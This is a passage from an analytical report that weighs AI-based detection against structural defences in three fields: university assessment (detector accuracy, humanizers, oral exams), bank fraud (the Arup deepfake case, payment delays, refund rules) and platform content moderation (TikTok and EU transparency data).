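| Epoch AI | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% | 10% / 11% (style imitation) |
| Karr and colleagues, 2013–15 abstracts | 0% / 0% | 3% / 16% (new abstracts) | 98.5% / 96% (Undetectable AI, all rewrites) |

Results on disguised text vary so much that a single accuracy figure for a detector means little. Pangram held up against StealthGPT in 2025 but failed almost completely against Undetectable AI in 2026. The two tests used different humanizers and different kinds of text, so they don't show that humanizers have overtaken detectors in general, but a university can't choose which humanizer its students use. Jabarian and Imas expected the arms race to continue, so they recommended regular public audits of detectors. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts still made sense, which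 matters because a humanizer that garbles an essay will lower the student's mark.

None of these three tests used student essays. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) comes closer by using real application essays written before ChatGPT. GPTZero and Pangram rarely labelled them "AI". False positives rose when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts, and rose again when they counted by applicant rather than by essay, since each applicant submitted several essays.

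So the 2023 findings no longer describe the best commercial detectors for English. It is less clear whether the bias against second-language writers has gone, because Epoch AI tested writing by well-known authors, and Karr and colleagues tested writing by published scholars. The old problems remain in other languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that one freely available detector flagged 81.4% of human-written passages in Kazakh, and usually scored human text as more AI-like than AI text. A detector trained on Kazakh told the two apart almost perfectly, but the threshold its developers set did not work for new human writers.

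### What a flag can prove

Suppose that students submit 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 2,000. The detector wrongly flags 1% of the human essays, which is 80, and catches 80% of the AI essays, which is 1,600. About 5% of its 1,680 flags are therefore false. If half the cheats or more then start using humanizers and the catch rate falls to 30%, the detector catches only 600 AI essays but still wrongly flags 80 human ones. About 12% of its 680 flags are now false, so a flag is weaker evidence of cheating, even though honest students are no more likely to be flagged than before.

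Flags are also weaker evidence in a class where few people cheat. If AI wrote only 200 of the 10,000 essays, a detector that catches 80% of them would raise 160 true flags and 98 false ones, so more than a third of the accused would be innocent. A teacher who sees a flag doesn't know how many students cheated. A detector that matched the best results above, wrongly flagging perhaps one honest essay in a thousand, would produce only eight false flags in the original example. But a student may write 40 essays in a degree, and at a 1% error rate an honest student would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a student whose style sets off the detector once is likely to set it off again.

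A correct flag may not show misconduct either. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the abstracts that Gemini had only polished, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing now carries a higher risk of punishment than cheating with a humanizer. This is somewhat overstated, since their prompt asked Gemini to rewrite the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond fixing grammar and would break the rules in many courses. But a teacher still can't tell from a detector's score whether the student or the chatbot came up with the argument, which is usually what the teacher wants to know.

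A plagiarism report shows the source a student copied, so the teacher and student can compare the two texts, but an AI score gives them nothing to compare. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026), a Washington State University memo to instructors, reports that a third of the AI-use cases that reached the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's output was the only evidence. The university had run 148,547 pieces of work through Turnitin in a single term, and Davis calculated that even a 1% error rate would mean about 1,485 false flags. That figure is a little high because it assumes that students wrote all of the work themselves. The university cancelled the AI detector in February 2026 but kept the plagiarism checker.

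Evidence of how the student worked, such as drafts, a document's revision history, or a conversation in which the student explains the essay, is more useful than a detector's flag. A flag might be a reason to ask for that evidence. But if the conversation settles the matter, the university could hold it without the detector.

### Changing the instructions or changing the task

*Talk is cheap* (Corbin, Dawson and Liu, 2025) divides universities' responses to AI into discursive and structural changes. A discursive change tells students what they may do. Many universities use "traffic lights", for example, where red means no AI and amber might allow it for checking grammar. Such labels work only if students understand them and choose to obey. The paper calls the result an "enforcement illusion", according to a summary by SARUA, an association of southern African universities.

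Structural defences change the task. Students might write the essay in class, sit a supervised exam, or hand in a project and then answer questions about it in person. An instructor who asks why a student chose one data set over another doesn't need to know who typed the report.

The University of Sydney has gone furthest in changing its assessments systematically. Its *The Sydney Assessment Framework* puts every assessment into one of two lanes, secure or open. Secure assessments take place in person under supervision, and the examiner decides whether students may use AI. Open assessments are unsupervised, and since the second semester of 2025 teachers have not been allowed to ban or restrict AI in them. The university reasons that a rule nobody can enforce mainly handicaps the students who follow it. Secure assessments are mostly set at the level of the degree, so not every course needs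 its own exam. The university's *Navigating AI in Higher Education* describes how faculties draw up a plan for each degree to show that every student's route through it includes enough secure assessment.

Australia's regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), had already recommended reforming assessment, and announced a more regulatory approach from 2026. Schools are also changing their assessments. From September 2026, the New South Wales school-leaving certificate may include only one take-home task, worth at most 15% of the marks that schools award (NSW Department of Education, *New rules for schools on AI in take-home HSC assessments*, 2026).

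The transition has been rough. 凤凰网's *为防AI作弊，澳大利亚高校重新拥抱口试和线下考试* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a Guardian report, describes complaints from staff at the Australian National University that the university had asked them to change their assessments less than two weeks before term, with almost no training. One called the response hysterical. The University of Queensland, which had begun a secure assessment policy earlier in the year, annoyed students by holding some oral exams at night and at weekends. These accounts contain a lot about workload but no evidence on whether students now cheat less.

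### Universities that dropped their detectors

Davis lists six other large American universities, including Berkeley and Michigan State, that have banned Turnitin's AI detector from misconduct cases. For *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*, Mashabane (2026) asked nine South African universities about their policies. Some had stopped using detectors, one had never used them, and many said a score alone could not prove misconduct.

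British universities have been leaving Turnitin for a different reason. The University of Southampton's *Turnitin* explains that the company planned new terms that would allow it to train AI services on students' work. Turnitin postponed the change but said it would return to it, so Southampton decided not to renew its contract after the 2026–27 academic year. Luckhurst's *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts* (2026) reports that Newcastle and Westminster have also decided not to renew. By late November, University College London was reviewing its use of Turnitin, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026). In the United States, Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) says the university let its AI detection lapse because of new contract terms.

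Not all of these universities left over accuracy. One that left over the use of student data might well buy a different detector, and Southampton is evaluating alternatives. Still, it is hard to call detectors unavoidable when universities can cancel them or never buy them.

Cancelling AI detection is easier for some departments than for others. At Washington State, faculty members complained to the Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* forum that the university had withdrawn the tool mid-semester and that some programmes could not replace written assignments with in-person ones.

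### What the alternatives cost

The staff time needed depends on which assessment replaces the essay. If 1,000 students sit a three-hour written exam with one invigilator for every 50 students, invigilation takes 60 hours. The exam also needs halls, but staff would have had to mark the essays anyway. If the same students each have a 25-minute oral exam with two examiners, the exams take more than 800 hours of staff time, not counting the time to book rooms.

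Supervised exams are cheap because they test less. In an exam hall, a student can't spend three weeks on archival research, revise a draft after criticism, or build a working product. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) teach students to plan AI products in a course at New York University (NYU). In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, they say that their open-ended questions about each student's project would not work in a timed exam with no materials. A university that bases all its marks on supervised exams would give up on some of what it set out to teach.

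Exams also suit some students much worse than others. Morgan (2026), in *AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind*, argues that many disabled students learn partly through the tools that universities now treat as a threat. A dyslexic student who dictates and edits with AI may do badly in a timed, handwritten exam. Sydney's framework lets examiners permit AI in a secure task, but this only helps if they do so. *The off-ramp* objects more broadly that, in the two-lane model, only the secure lane counts as proof that a student deserves the degree, so progress towards more inclusive assessment in the open lane counts for little. Extra time, a separate room and a choice of formats would meet part of this objection, but they all need staff.

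Distance learners may not be able to come to an exam hall. A university can pay for supervised local test centres, but these are inconvenient for students who live in remote areas or look after a relative.

Supervised exams are not completely secure either. SBS News' *A tiny camera. A hidden earpiece. And someone waiting outside the exam* (2026) describes hidden equipment that is getting harder to detect and more profitable to sell, and Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) reports an expert's warning that a case in New Zealand was "the tip of the iceberg". Supervision is partly a form of detection, but invigilators look for physical objects, and finding one is much better evidence of cheating than an AI detector's score. Inspecting glasses at the door is tedious but doesn't require AI.

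### When AI runs the exam

The distinction between detecting misuse and redesigning the task is hardest to draw when the redesign itself depends on AI. Ipeirotis noticed that students who had handed in thoughtful written analyses often couldn't explain a single decision in them. He and Rizakos built an AI examiner that talks to each student, which he described to Fortune (2026) as "fighting fire with fire". The examiner is defensive AI, although it doesn't try to recognise AI text.

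The student logs in from home whenever they choose. One AI agent checks who they are, another asks about their project, and a third discusses a case from the course. Three language models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-5) then grade the transcript separately, read one another's grades and reasons, and revise their own. A final model writes the grade and the feedback. If the graders still disagree too much, a person reviews the exam, as happened with one of the 37 students in spring 2026.

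Grading cost between 29 cents and a dollar per exam, within a $99 monthly subscription for the voice system. For 1,000 students, Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that AI would cost about $3,400, compared with $25,000 for two human graders at $25 an hour. However, the AI examiner needed many fixes. In the first term, nearly a third of its turns contained several questions at once. When told to choose a case at random, it picked the same one in six of seven exams, so students could have told their friends which case to expect. The developers moved the random choice into ordinary code. The share of turns with several questions fell to 11% in the second term.

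In the first term, the share of marks on which all three grading models agreed exactly rose from 29% to 74% after the models compared their assessments. But agreement doesn't show that the marks were right. The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded the first 36 exams, and the instructor's marks matched those of the most lenient model. After reading the evidence for the stricter marks, the instructor accepted most of them. This comparison was informal, and the instructor had already seen the AI's reasons, so a proper test would need examiners who hadn't.

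In each survey, about two thirds or more of the students who responded agreed that the exam tested their understanding, but 83% in the first term and 63% in the second found it more stressful than a written exam. Some students with anxiety preferred it to being examined by a professor. Others struggled to put their thoughts into English quickly, and a student with a stutter could do badly for reasons unrelated to the course.

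The exam also wasn't secure, because students took it at home. They recorded themselves on a webcam, but Ipeirotis and Rizakos admit that another AI could feed students answers through a headset and that no one could reliably tell from the recording. A human examiner would have the same problem on a video call, but less of it in the same room.

NYU Stern's *Viva* has grown quickly. By November 2026, more than 1,000 students had taken an exam on it. Any instructor anywhere can use it free during its trial, and the instructor has the final say over every grade.

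AI proctoring, in which software watches candidates through a webcam and flags suspicious behaviour, is a weaker option. It lets students take written exams remotely, but it is another form of detection and has the same problem of false positives. A student with a tic, or with a child in the next room, will probably have to explain themselves more often than others.

### Which sense of "unavoidable" applies

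Education gives almost no support to the claim that only defensive AI works. Detectors fail when students disguise their text, while exam halls and oral exams work without AI, though imperfectly.

The economic case is better but narrow. Ipeirotis and Rizakos claim only that an AI oral exam is better than no oral exam, which they take to be the realistic alternative in most courses. That may be true for a course with 1,000 students, a project that can't be tested in an exam hall, and no money for examiners. But a teacher could instead question one student in ten, chosen at random after everyone has handed in their work. At 25 minutes each, questioning 100 students would take one examiner about 42 hours. Students who knew they might have to explain any essay would have a reason to understand all of them. Questioning a sample does deter cheating less than examining everyone, and it wouldn't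 help grade the other 900 students.

Universities also face some strategic pressure, but it doesn't push them towards AI detection. Students who want to cheat are already enrolled and can't easily submit their essays to a less protected university, so one university's detector does little to send cheats to another. The pressure comes more from reputation. *Why banning the banning of AI in assessment*, which defends Sydney's policy, predicts that universities that only change their instructions could lose employers' trust and then enrolments. If so, they would have to follow Sydney in adopting supervised assessment, most of which needs a room and a supervisor.

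## Fraud: detection, delay and who pays for the loss

A bank has to judge most payments remotely and within a second or two. The defences that can help depend on who orders the payment. In unauthorised fraud, a criminal uses somebody else's card details or breaks into their account. In authorised fraud, a criminal deceives account holders into sending the money themselves. Most people call this a scam, and British banks call it authorised push payment (APP) fraud.

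Banks have used machine learning against unauthorised fraud since the early 1990s, when American card issuers began to score payments with a neural network called Falcon. Cloned voices, fake video and AI-written messages matter mostly in authorised fraud, where the criminal has to fool a person instead of a computer. The two kinds overlap. For example, a criminal might use a cloned voice to persuade a customer to read out a login code, then use the code to make an unauthorised payment.

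### How much of the loss involves AI

UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that British fraud losses came to £1.28 billion in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Unauthorised losses fell by 5% to £703 million, while authorised losses rose by 19% to £576 million.

People reported losses of $20.9 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, the first year the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, 22,364 of about a million complaints mentioned AI. These made up roughly 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. The FBI thinks the true figures may be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims have no reason to suspect AI when they receive a well-written email, so they wouldn't mention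 it in a complaint.

UK Finance classifies scams by the criminal's story, not the tools used, so its figures give only indirect evidence about AI. AI fakes most obviously help criminals who pose as somebody the victim trusts, and those scams are shrinking in Britain. "CEO scams", in which the criminal poses as the victim's boss, cost £5.6 million in 2025, less than half the 2024 figure, and the 197 cases were the fewest on record. Losses to fake invoices and to criminals posing as bank staff or police also fell. The growth in losses came from fake investments, fake sellers, romance scams and bogus fees, which together cost £437 million.

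These figures don't show that AI is unimportant. UK Finance counts only cases in which somebody lost money, so criminals may be trying more fakes and succeeding with fewer of them. They may also be using AI to write the advertisements and romantic messages behind the scams that are growing. The American figures for impersonation are much worse. Criminals who posed as bosses or suppliers by email took over $3 billion in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*.

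### Screening payments in bulk

When a customer pays by card, the bank's screening model scores the payment by comparing it with the customer's usual behaviour, using details such as the amount, shop, device and time since the last purchase. If the score is very high, the bank declines the payment. If it is only fairly high, the bank may ask the customer to confirm it.

Suppose a bank handles ten million card payments a day and one in 2,000 is fraudulent. If people checked each payment for ten seconds, the bank would need about 3,500 of them working eight-hour days, and customers would still have to wait at the till. Now suppose a model catches 70% of the frauds and wrongly stops one honest payment in 1,000. It stops 3,500 fraudulent payments and about 10,000 honest ones, so roughly three in four stopped payments are honest. A bank can tolerate that ratio because a cardholder can usually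 clear up the mistake by tapping a button, but a university could not accept it for accusations of cheating.

The reported results are good, though they rarely show how much AI contributed. British banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 criminals tried to take, but that total includes fraud stopped by every kind of control. The US Treasury announced in October 2024 that it had prevented or recovered more than $4 billion in fraud and improper payments in a year, up from about $650 million the year before. It attributed $1 billion of this to finding cheque fraud faster with machine learning.

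Fixed rules, such as blocking every foreign purchase above £500, could run just as quickly but would presumably stop far more honest customers for each fraud they caught. So for card payments, AI screening is close to unavoidable in the economic sense. It still works alongside defences that use no AI, such as chip cards and one-time passcodes. UK Finance credits passcodes and similar checks with reducing the average loss, which for online and phone purchases has fallen from about £300 to £132 in a decade. Criminals have compensated by committing more of these frauds, and the number of cases has more than doubled since 2016.

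Screening has fewer signs of fraud to detect when customers make the payment themselves, because the payment comes from the right phone, in the right place, after a correct login. Screening can still check for a new payee, an unusual amount or hesitant typing, but investment scams often start with small payments, which make the later, larger ones look normal. Romance scam victims make nearly ten payments on average.

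### Barr's case for AI against AI

In his April 2025 speech *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr argued that fraudsters have a built-in advantage. They can try many approaches on many people at little cost, and need only a few to succeed. Banks have to test and review each new defence, and one failure can be very expensive. Barr therefore wanted banks' identity checks to "evolve in kind", with AI that analyses faces, voices and the way people use their devices. He also suggested that regulators use AI to spot patterns of fraud across banks in real time.

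The premise that attempts are cheap supports structural defences at least as well as it supports detection. If criminals can make a thousand fakes for almost nothing, a detector that misses one in a hundred lets ten through. As Barr explains, some deepfake generators are trained against a second model that tries to recognise fakes, so a better detector can help train a better generator. A structural defence, such as a rule that the bank must ring the customer back, is equally effective whether the fake is crude or perfect.

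Barr recommended other measures besides AI. He advised customers to verify unusual requests through a separate channel and said that "we ought to expect and appreciate a little friction" in protecting money. He also wanted tougher penalties and more sharing of fraud data between banks. The speech is often closer to ordinary security advice than its title suggests.

### The Arup video call

Barr's main example was a fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm. In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. The employee was suspicious at first, Fortune (2024) reported. An AI email filter might have caught the message. Calling the chief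 financial officer on the number in the company directory would also have ended the fraud before any money moved.

The employee then joined a video conference with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Hong Kong police said the criminals had taken footage of the real people from YouTube and recorded the meeting in advance, and that it did not include any dialogue with the victim, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). The fake chief financial officer gave instructions and ended the meeting in a hurry.

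An AI detector running on the call might have recognised the fakes, but almost any question would have exposed them, because a recording can't answer. Newer fakes can hold a conversation, so a better test is a question that only the real person could answer. Barr describes how a Ferrari executive used one to expose a caller who was imitating the chief executive's southern Italian accent. This test fails if the criminals have found the answer in the real person's emails, but ringing back on a known number still works.

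China Daily (2024) reported that the criminals sent more payment instructions by instant message after the meeting. The employee made 15 transfers, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million), to five Hong Kong bank accounts within a week. Many companies require a second person to approve large payments, which needs no AI. That check might not have been enough here, because police said other Arup employees had also been told to attend the meeting, according to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*. A second approver who had watched the same video would probably have agreed unless they had contacted head office separately.

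The bank also had a chance to stop the fraud. The transfers averaged about HK$13 million each, which would be unusual for a family's account but perhaps not for an engineering firm's. UK Finance likewise says that fraudulent payments are harder to spot among business customers because they regularly make large payments. A 24-hour hold on each transfer would have saved at most the last day's money, since the employee discovered the fraud only after making all 15 transfers. If the bank had used the hold to call Arup's head office, it could have saved all the money.

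The receiving banks took in an average of HK$40 million per account. If the accounts were new or normally held small sums, screening or a fixed limit on what a new account can receive might have flagged them.

The fraud came to light when the employee raised the payments with headquarters, according to Dezeen. This was in effect the missing call-back, made a week late. Defensive AI could have helped at nearly every stage, particularly if staff ignored the company's rules, but a non-AI defence was also available at every stage. Hardware-backed login would not have helped, because the criminals did not break into any of Arup's systems.

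Frauds like this were also rare. Hong Kong counted three deepfake video scams between 2023 and mid-2024, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*. One was a scheme to obtain loans of about HK$200,000, a thousandth of what Arup lost.

### Defences that don't need AI

A call-back works because the defender chooses the channel. The clerk has to take the number from the company's own records, since the criminal can supply one in the message. The call takes a few minutes for each new or changed account, and some cyber insurers make it a condition of cover. But people skip it, especially when the supposed boss is impatient. No good trial has measured how often call-backs stop fraud, so the evidence is mostly cases like Arup's.

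Hardware-backed login protects against stolen passwords and codes. A security key or passkey never sends its secret to the website and works only on the site where the user registered it, so a fake site gets nothing it can use. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017, when it began requiring security keys. Passkeys would also help with a common British card fraud, in which criminals trick customers into reading out a one-time passcode and then use it to add the card to their own digital wallets, because there would be no code to read out. But hardware-backed login doesn't stop a scam victim who is determined to pay, since the victim can log in with the key and make the payment.

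Payee-name checks compare the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account. Britain's largest banks introduced them from 2020, and they soon covered about 90% of the relevant transfers, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator. Between 2020 and 2025, losses to invoice scams fell from £68.8 million to £41.3 million and the number of cases halved. Banks made other changes in those years, so name checks can't account for all of the improvement. The checks don't stop a fake investment firm that has opened an account in its own name. Scams in which the victim pays the intended account, but that account belongs to the criminal, have grown from less than half of authorised losses in 2020 to about three quarters. This may be partly because name checks led criminals to switch to these scams.

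A payment delay gives the victim time to talk to somebody and removes the urgency that scams depend on. Since October 2024, British banks with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days, where previously they had until the end of the next business day. A delay alone may not change the victim's mind, as the Arup case suggests, so it works best when somebody uses the time to ask questions.

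Bank branches have long done this by hand. Under a British scheme called the Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect a scam call the police. In one case in April 2025, a couple who had paid roofers £16,000 for guttering work came back to the bank for another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside. Police arrested the roofers. UK Finance says about 12,000 calls under the scheme stopped £58.8 million from being stolen in 2025. That is roughly a tenth of the amount lost to authorised fraud, and the scheme can only help customers who go to a branch.

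Account locks let customers put some of their savings out of reach in advance. Singapore's largest banks introduced them in late 2023. Customers can't send locked money through the app, and have to unlock it through a slower route, such as visiting a branch. A criminal who takes over the phone can't transfer the locked money, and a victim acting under pressure has to go through the slower route first. Cautious customers are probably the ones who sign up, though, so an optional lock may leave many who need it unprotected.

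### Phishing training

Not every non-AI measure works. Researchers tested a very common one, phishing training for staff, by sending ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital group. Some employees who clicked received training on the spot, and others received none. The trained groups' failure rate on later tests was less than two percentage points lower. Having recently completed the annual security course made no significant difference.

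One reason is that about three quarters of people spent a minute or less on the material. An interactive format might do better. People who finished interactive lessons clicked less afterwards, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The researchers recommended putting the effort into technical measures instead, such as two-factor login and password managers that refuse to fill in a password on the wrong site.

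Phishing training doesn't use AI, but it is still a form of detection because it relies on employees to recognise each fake, which better AI-written messages will make harder. A call-back rule or a security key doesn't depend on the employee noticing anything, though the employee does have to follow the rule. The trial is therefore a reasonable argument for buying AI filters instead of more training, but a poor one for buying them instead of security keys or adopting call-back rules.

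### Making banks pay

A bank that loses nothing when a customer falls for a scam has little financial reason to slow payments down or buy better screening. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to refund most victims of authorised fraud within five business days, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost equally. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities paying into British accounts. It excludes transfers abroad and to cryptocurrency exchanges, and firms can refuse customers who were grossly careless. It would not have covered Arup, which was too large, and Arup's loss was far above the limit.

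Frontier Economics compared the first year of the rule with the last nine months of 2023. Scam losses on Faster Payments, the system for near-instant transfers, were about 21% lower, equivalent to £73 million a year. Banks repaid 65% of what victims lost, up from 54%. There was no control group, because the rule applied to every firm at once. But the firms with the worst records improved most. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%. Some of that improvement may have happened without the rule, since firms with unusually bad figures tend to get better anyway. But interviews also suggest that the rule had an effect. One firm that had not previously refunded most victims told Frontier that the new rule was "the main driver behind the investment".

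UK Finance, the banks' trade body, disputes how much this proves, because its own figures show authorised losses rising by 19% in 2025. Frontier counts a scam when it happens and includes only those reported within six months, whereas UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims closed in 2025 concern scams from before the rule. This delay also means Frontier can't yet tell whether the rule has reduced investment scams, which cause the largest losses.

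Some fraud has probably moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses from scam payments abroad rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. Firms also spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims. If the rule caused the whole rise in foreign scams, and also reduced the scams that victims haven't yet reported, Frontier estimates a net result between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain a year. It thinks the true result is better, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

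### More checks or more AI?

British firms responded to the rule with both detection and delay. Frontier Economics asked 23 payment firms what they had done since 2023 to stop customers sending money to criminals. Twenty had expanded their own monitoring and customer profiling, and several of those mentioned machine learning. About 15 had changed their warnings to customers, about 12 had their staff intervene more often, and eight had introduced holds on risky payments. Twelve used outside suppliers for some of the work. A founder of a fraud technology company said that investor presentations now cited British banks' liability as a reason to invest.

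The firms often used AI to decide whom to delay. After the rule came in, about £116 in every £1 million sent through Faster Payments went to scammers. A bank that held every transfer would delay more than £8,000 of honest payments for each £1 of fraud, and many customers would leave. It could instead use a simple rule, such as holding first payments above £1,000 to a new payee, but that would still delay many people paying builders. Some firms told Frontier that they had moved from simple value limits to analysing the type of scam and the customer's risk. AI makes friction practical by helping banks choose which payments to delay, and the friction, often a phone call from trained staff, persuades the victim to stop.

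Singapore gives firms more specific instructions. Under its Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, banks must impose a 12-hour cooling-off period after a customer activates a new digital security token, send instant alerts, and give customers a "kill switch" that blocks their account. They must also monitor accounts for sudden draining, which in practice requires automated screening. If the bank has failed in one of these duties, it pays for the loss. If the bank has met its duties but the phone company has not, the phone company pays. Otherwise the customer bears the loss. Banks therefore have a strong reason to adopt the listed measures but much less reason to go beyond them. The framework covers phishing that leads to unauthorised payments, but not payments that customers knowingly make to a fake investment firm.

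Britain's rule lets banks choose their methods, but it gives only the firms that handle the payment a reason to act. Two thirds of British authorised fraud cases start online, and a bank can't check whether a car advertised on social media exists. UK Finance wants a law that makes online marketplaces verify sellers and offer secure payment. Its members would gain if other industries shared the cost, but the law would also be a structural defence against purchase scams, which make up 71% of cases.

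Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act, which parliament passed in February 2025, allows the government to require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Companies that fail to do so face large fines, and victims can seek compensation from them but don't get an automatic refund. The law doesn't require AI, although a platform with millions of advertisements may find it cheaper to screen them with AI than to verify every advertiser. Britain's payments regulator planned to consult in December 2026 on changes to its own reimbursement rule, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

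## Content moderation: when volume exceeds human review

Social media companies have to judge videos, jokes and insults in dozens of languages, and people post far more of them than the companies' staff can look at. Checking a post takes a moderator about as long as it did ten years ago, but anyone with a language model can now produce one in a second. If a faker needs ten minutes to write a false product review and a moderator needs 15 seconds to check it, one moderator can keep up with 40 fakers. With a language model that writes the review in one second, one faker can keep 15 moderators busy.

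### How many moderators TikTok would need

TikTok users published more than 42.2 billion videos between April and June 2026, or about 464 million a day, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), which gives the company's own figures. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022) describes a moderator in Colombia whose target was 900 videos a day, with about 15 seconds to view each. At that pace, reviewing every video would take 515,000 moderators working every day, or about 720,000 on five-day weeks, while TikTok reports having 3,738 moderators for the whole EU.

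AI misuse seems to explain little of this. Of the 750,185 videos that TikTok removed in Kenya in those months, nearly 11,000 broke its rules on edited and AI-generated media. TikTok may have removed other AI videos under different rules, but people with phones already post far too much for anyone to check by hand.

Far fewer moderators are needed if people check only the removals. TikTok took down 188.3 million videos worldwide in the same quarter, about 2.1 million a day. At 15 seconds a video, about 3,200 moderators working five-day weeks could check them all, and TikTok already employs more than that for the EU. The real number would be higher, because hard cases take longer and the staff would have to cover every language. The volume of uploads makes it impossible to search by hand, but it doesn't require a machine to make the final decision. TikTok's automated systems nevertheless both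 found and removed 97.4% of the videos it took down.

### Which kinds of automation are AI

The simplest automated method is fingerprint matching, which needs no AI. A program turns each known image or video into a short code, then compares the code of each new upload with the list. Resized or slightly altered copies can still be caught because their codes are nearly the same. Platforms use this method against terrorist propaganda and against sexual abuse imagery that investigators have already identified. It makes few mistakes, but it can't detect new material, so it is weak against a generator that makes a fresh image every time.

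Trained classifiers are AI. They work like Pangram's essay detector but learn from examples of content such as bullying. When a company changes its rules, it needs new examples.

A language model can instead read the written policy together with the post and decide whether the post breaks it, so the company can change a rule by editing the policy. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of open models for this job, in October 2025. Each decision takes much more computing than a classifier needs, so a platform may use classifiers to choose which posts the language model reads.

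TikTok's 97.4% combines "trend models and AI moderation", so it doesn't give the share that language models decide.

### Error rates in the EU's data

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database and publish summary reports twice a year. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today.

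Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the database with the summary reports for the second half of 2025 and found that the two often conflict. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their summaries but did not mark a single decision in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, although it took them almost instantly. The platforms also reported how well their automated systems perform:

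| Platform | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 98% | 94% |
| X | 99.8% | 99% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% |
| Facebook | 96% | 52% |
| YouTube (user content) | 86% | 0.15% |

Precision is the share of the system's removals that were right, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that it caught. By Facebook's own figures, about four in 100 automated actions were mistakes, and the system missed about half of the rule-breaking posts. Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100%, but a system that removed nothing would score almost as high, because nearly all posts obey the rules. YouTube's recall is so low that the company may have calculated it differently from the others.

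Facebook reported that it took about 172 million actions on its own initiative under its terms in those six months. If all of them were automated and 4% were wrong, Facebook made nearly seven million mistakes in the EU.

Appeals give a partial check on what the companies report about themselves. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. Independent settlement bodies, which reviewed over 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025, overturned 52% of the cases they closed. Neither figure measures AI's error rate, because people appeal mostly when they think the decision was wrong, and staff made some of the original decisions.

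In the second quarter of 2025, automated systems made about 87% of TikTok's removals worldwide, and TikTok later reinstated 3.9% of the removed videos, according to the Daily Star's *TikTok removed over 16 million videos from Bangladesh*. A year later the automated share was 97.4% and TikTok reinstated 3.3%. This suggests that the extra automation did not make removals less reliable, provided that users found it just as easy to appeal, which they may not have. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did not let users challenge decisions effectively, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). Reinstatements also don't account for harmful posts that stay up.

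### Replacing contract moderators

TikTok has cut its EU moderators by about 41% since October 2024, when it had 6,354, although it added 64 in the most recent half-year. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) lists Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe among the places affected in July. Not all of the work was automated. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes how the platforms laid off hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain while moving part of the work elsewhere. Some of the workers TikTok dismissed are contesting the decision, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026).

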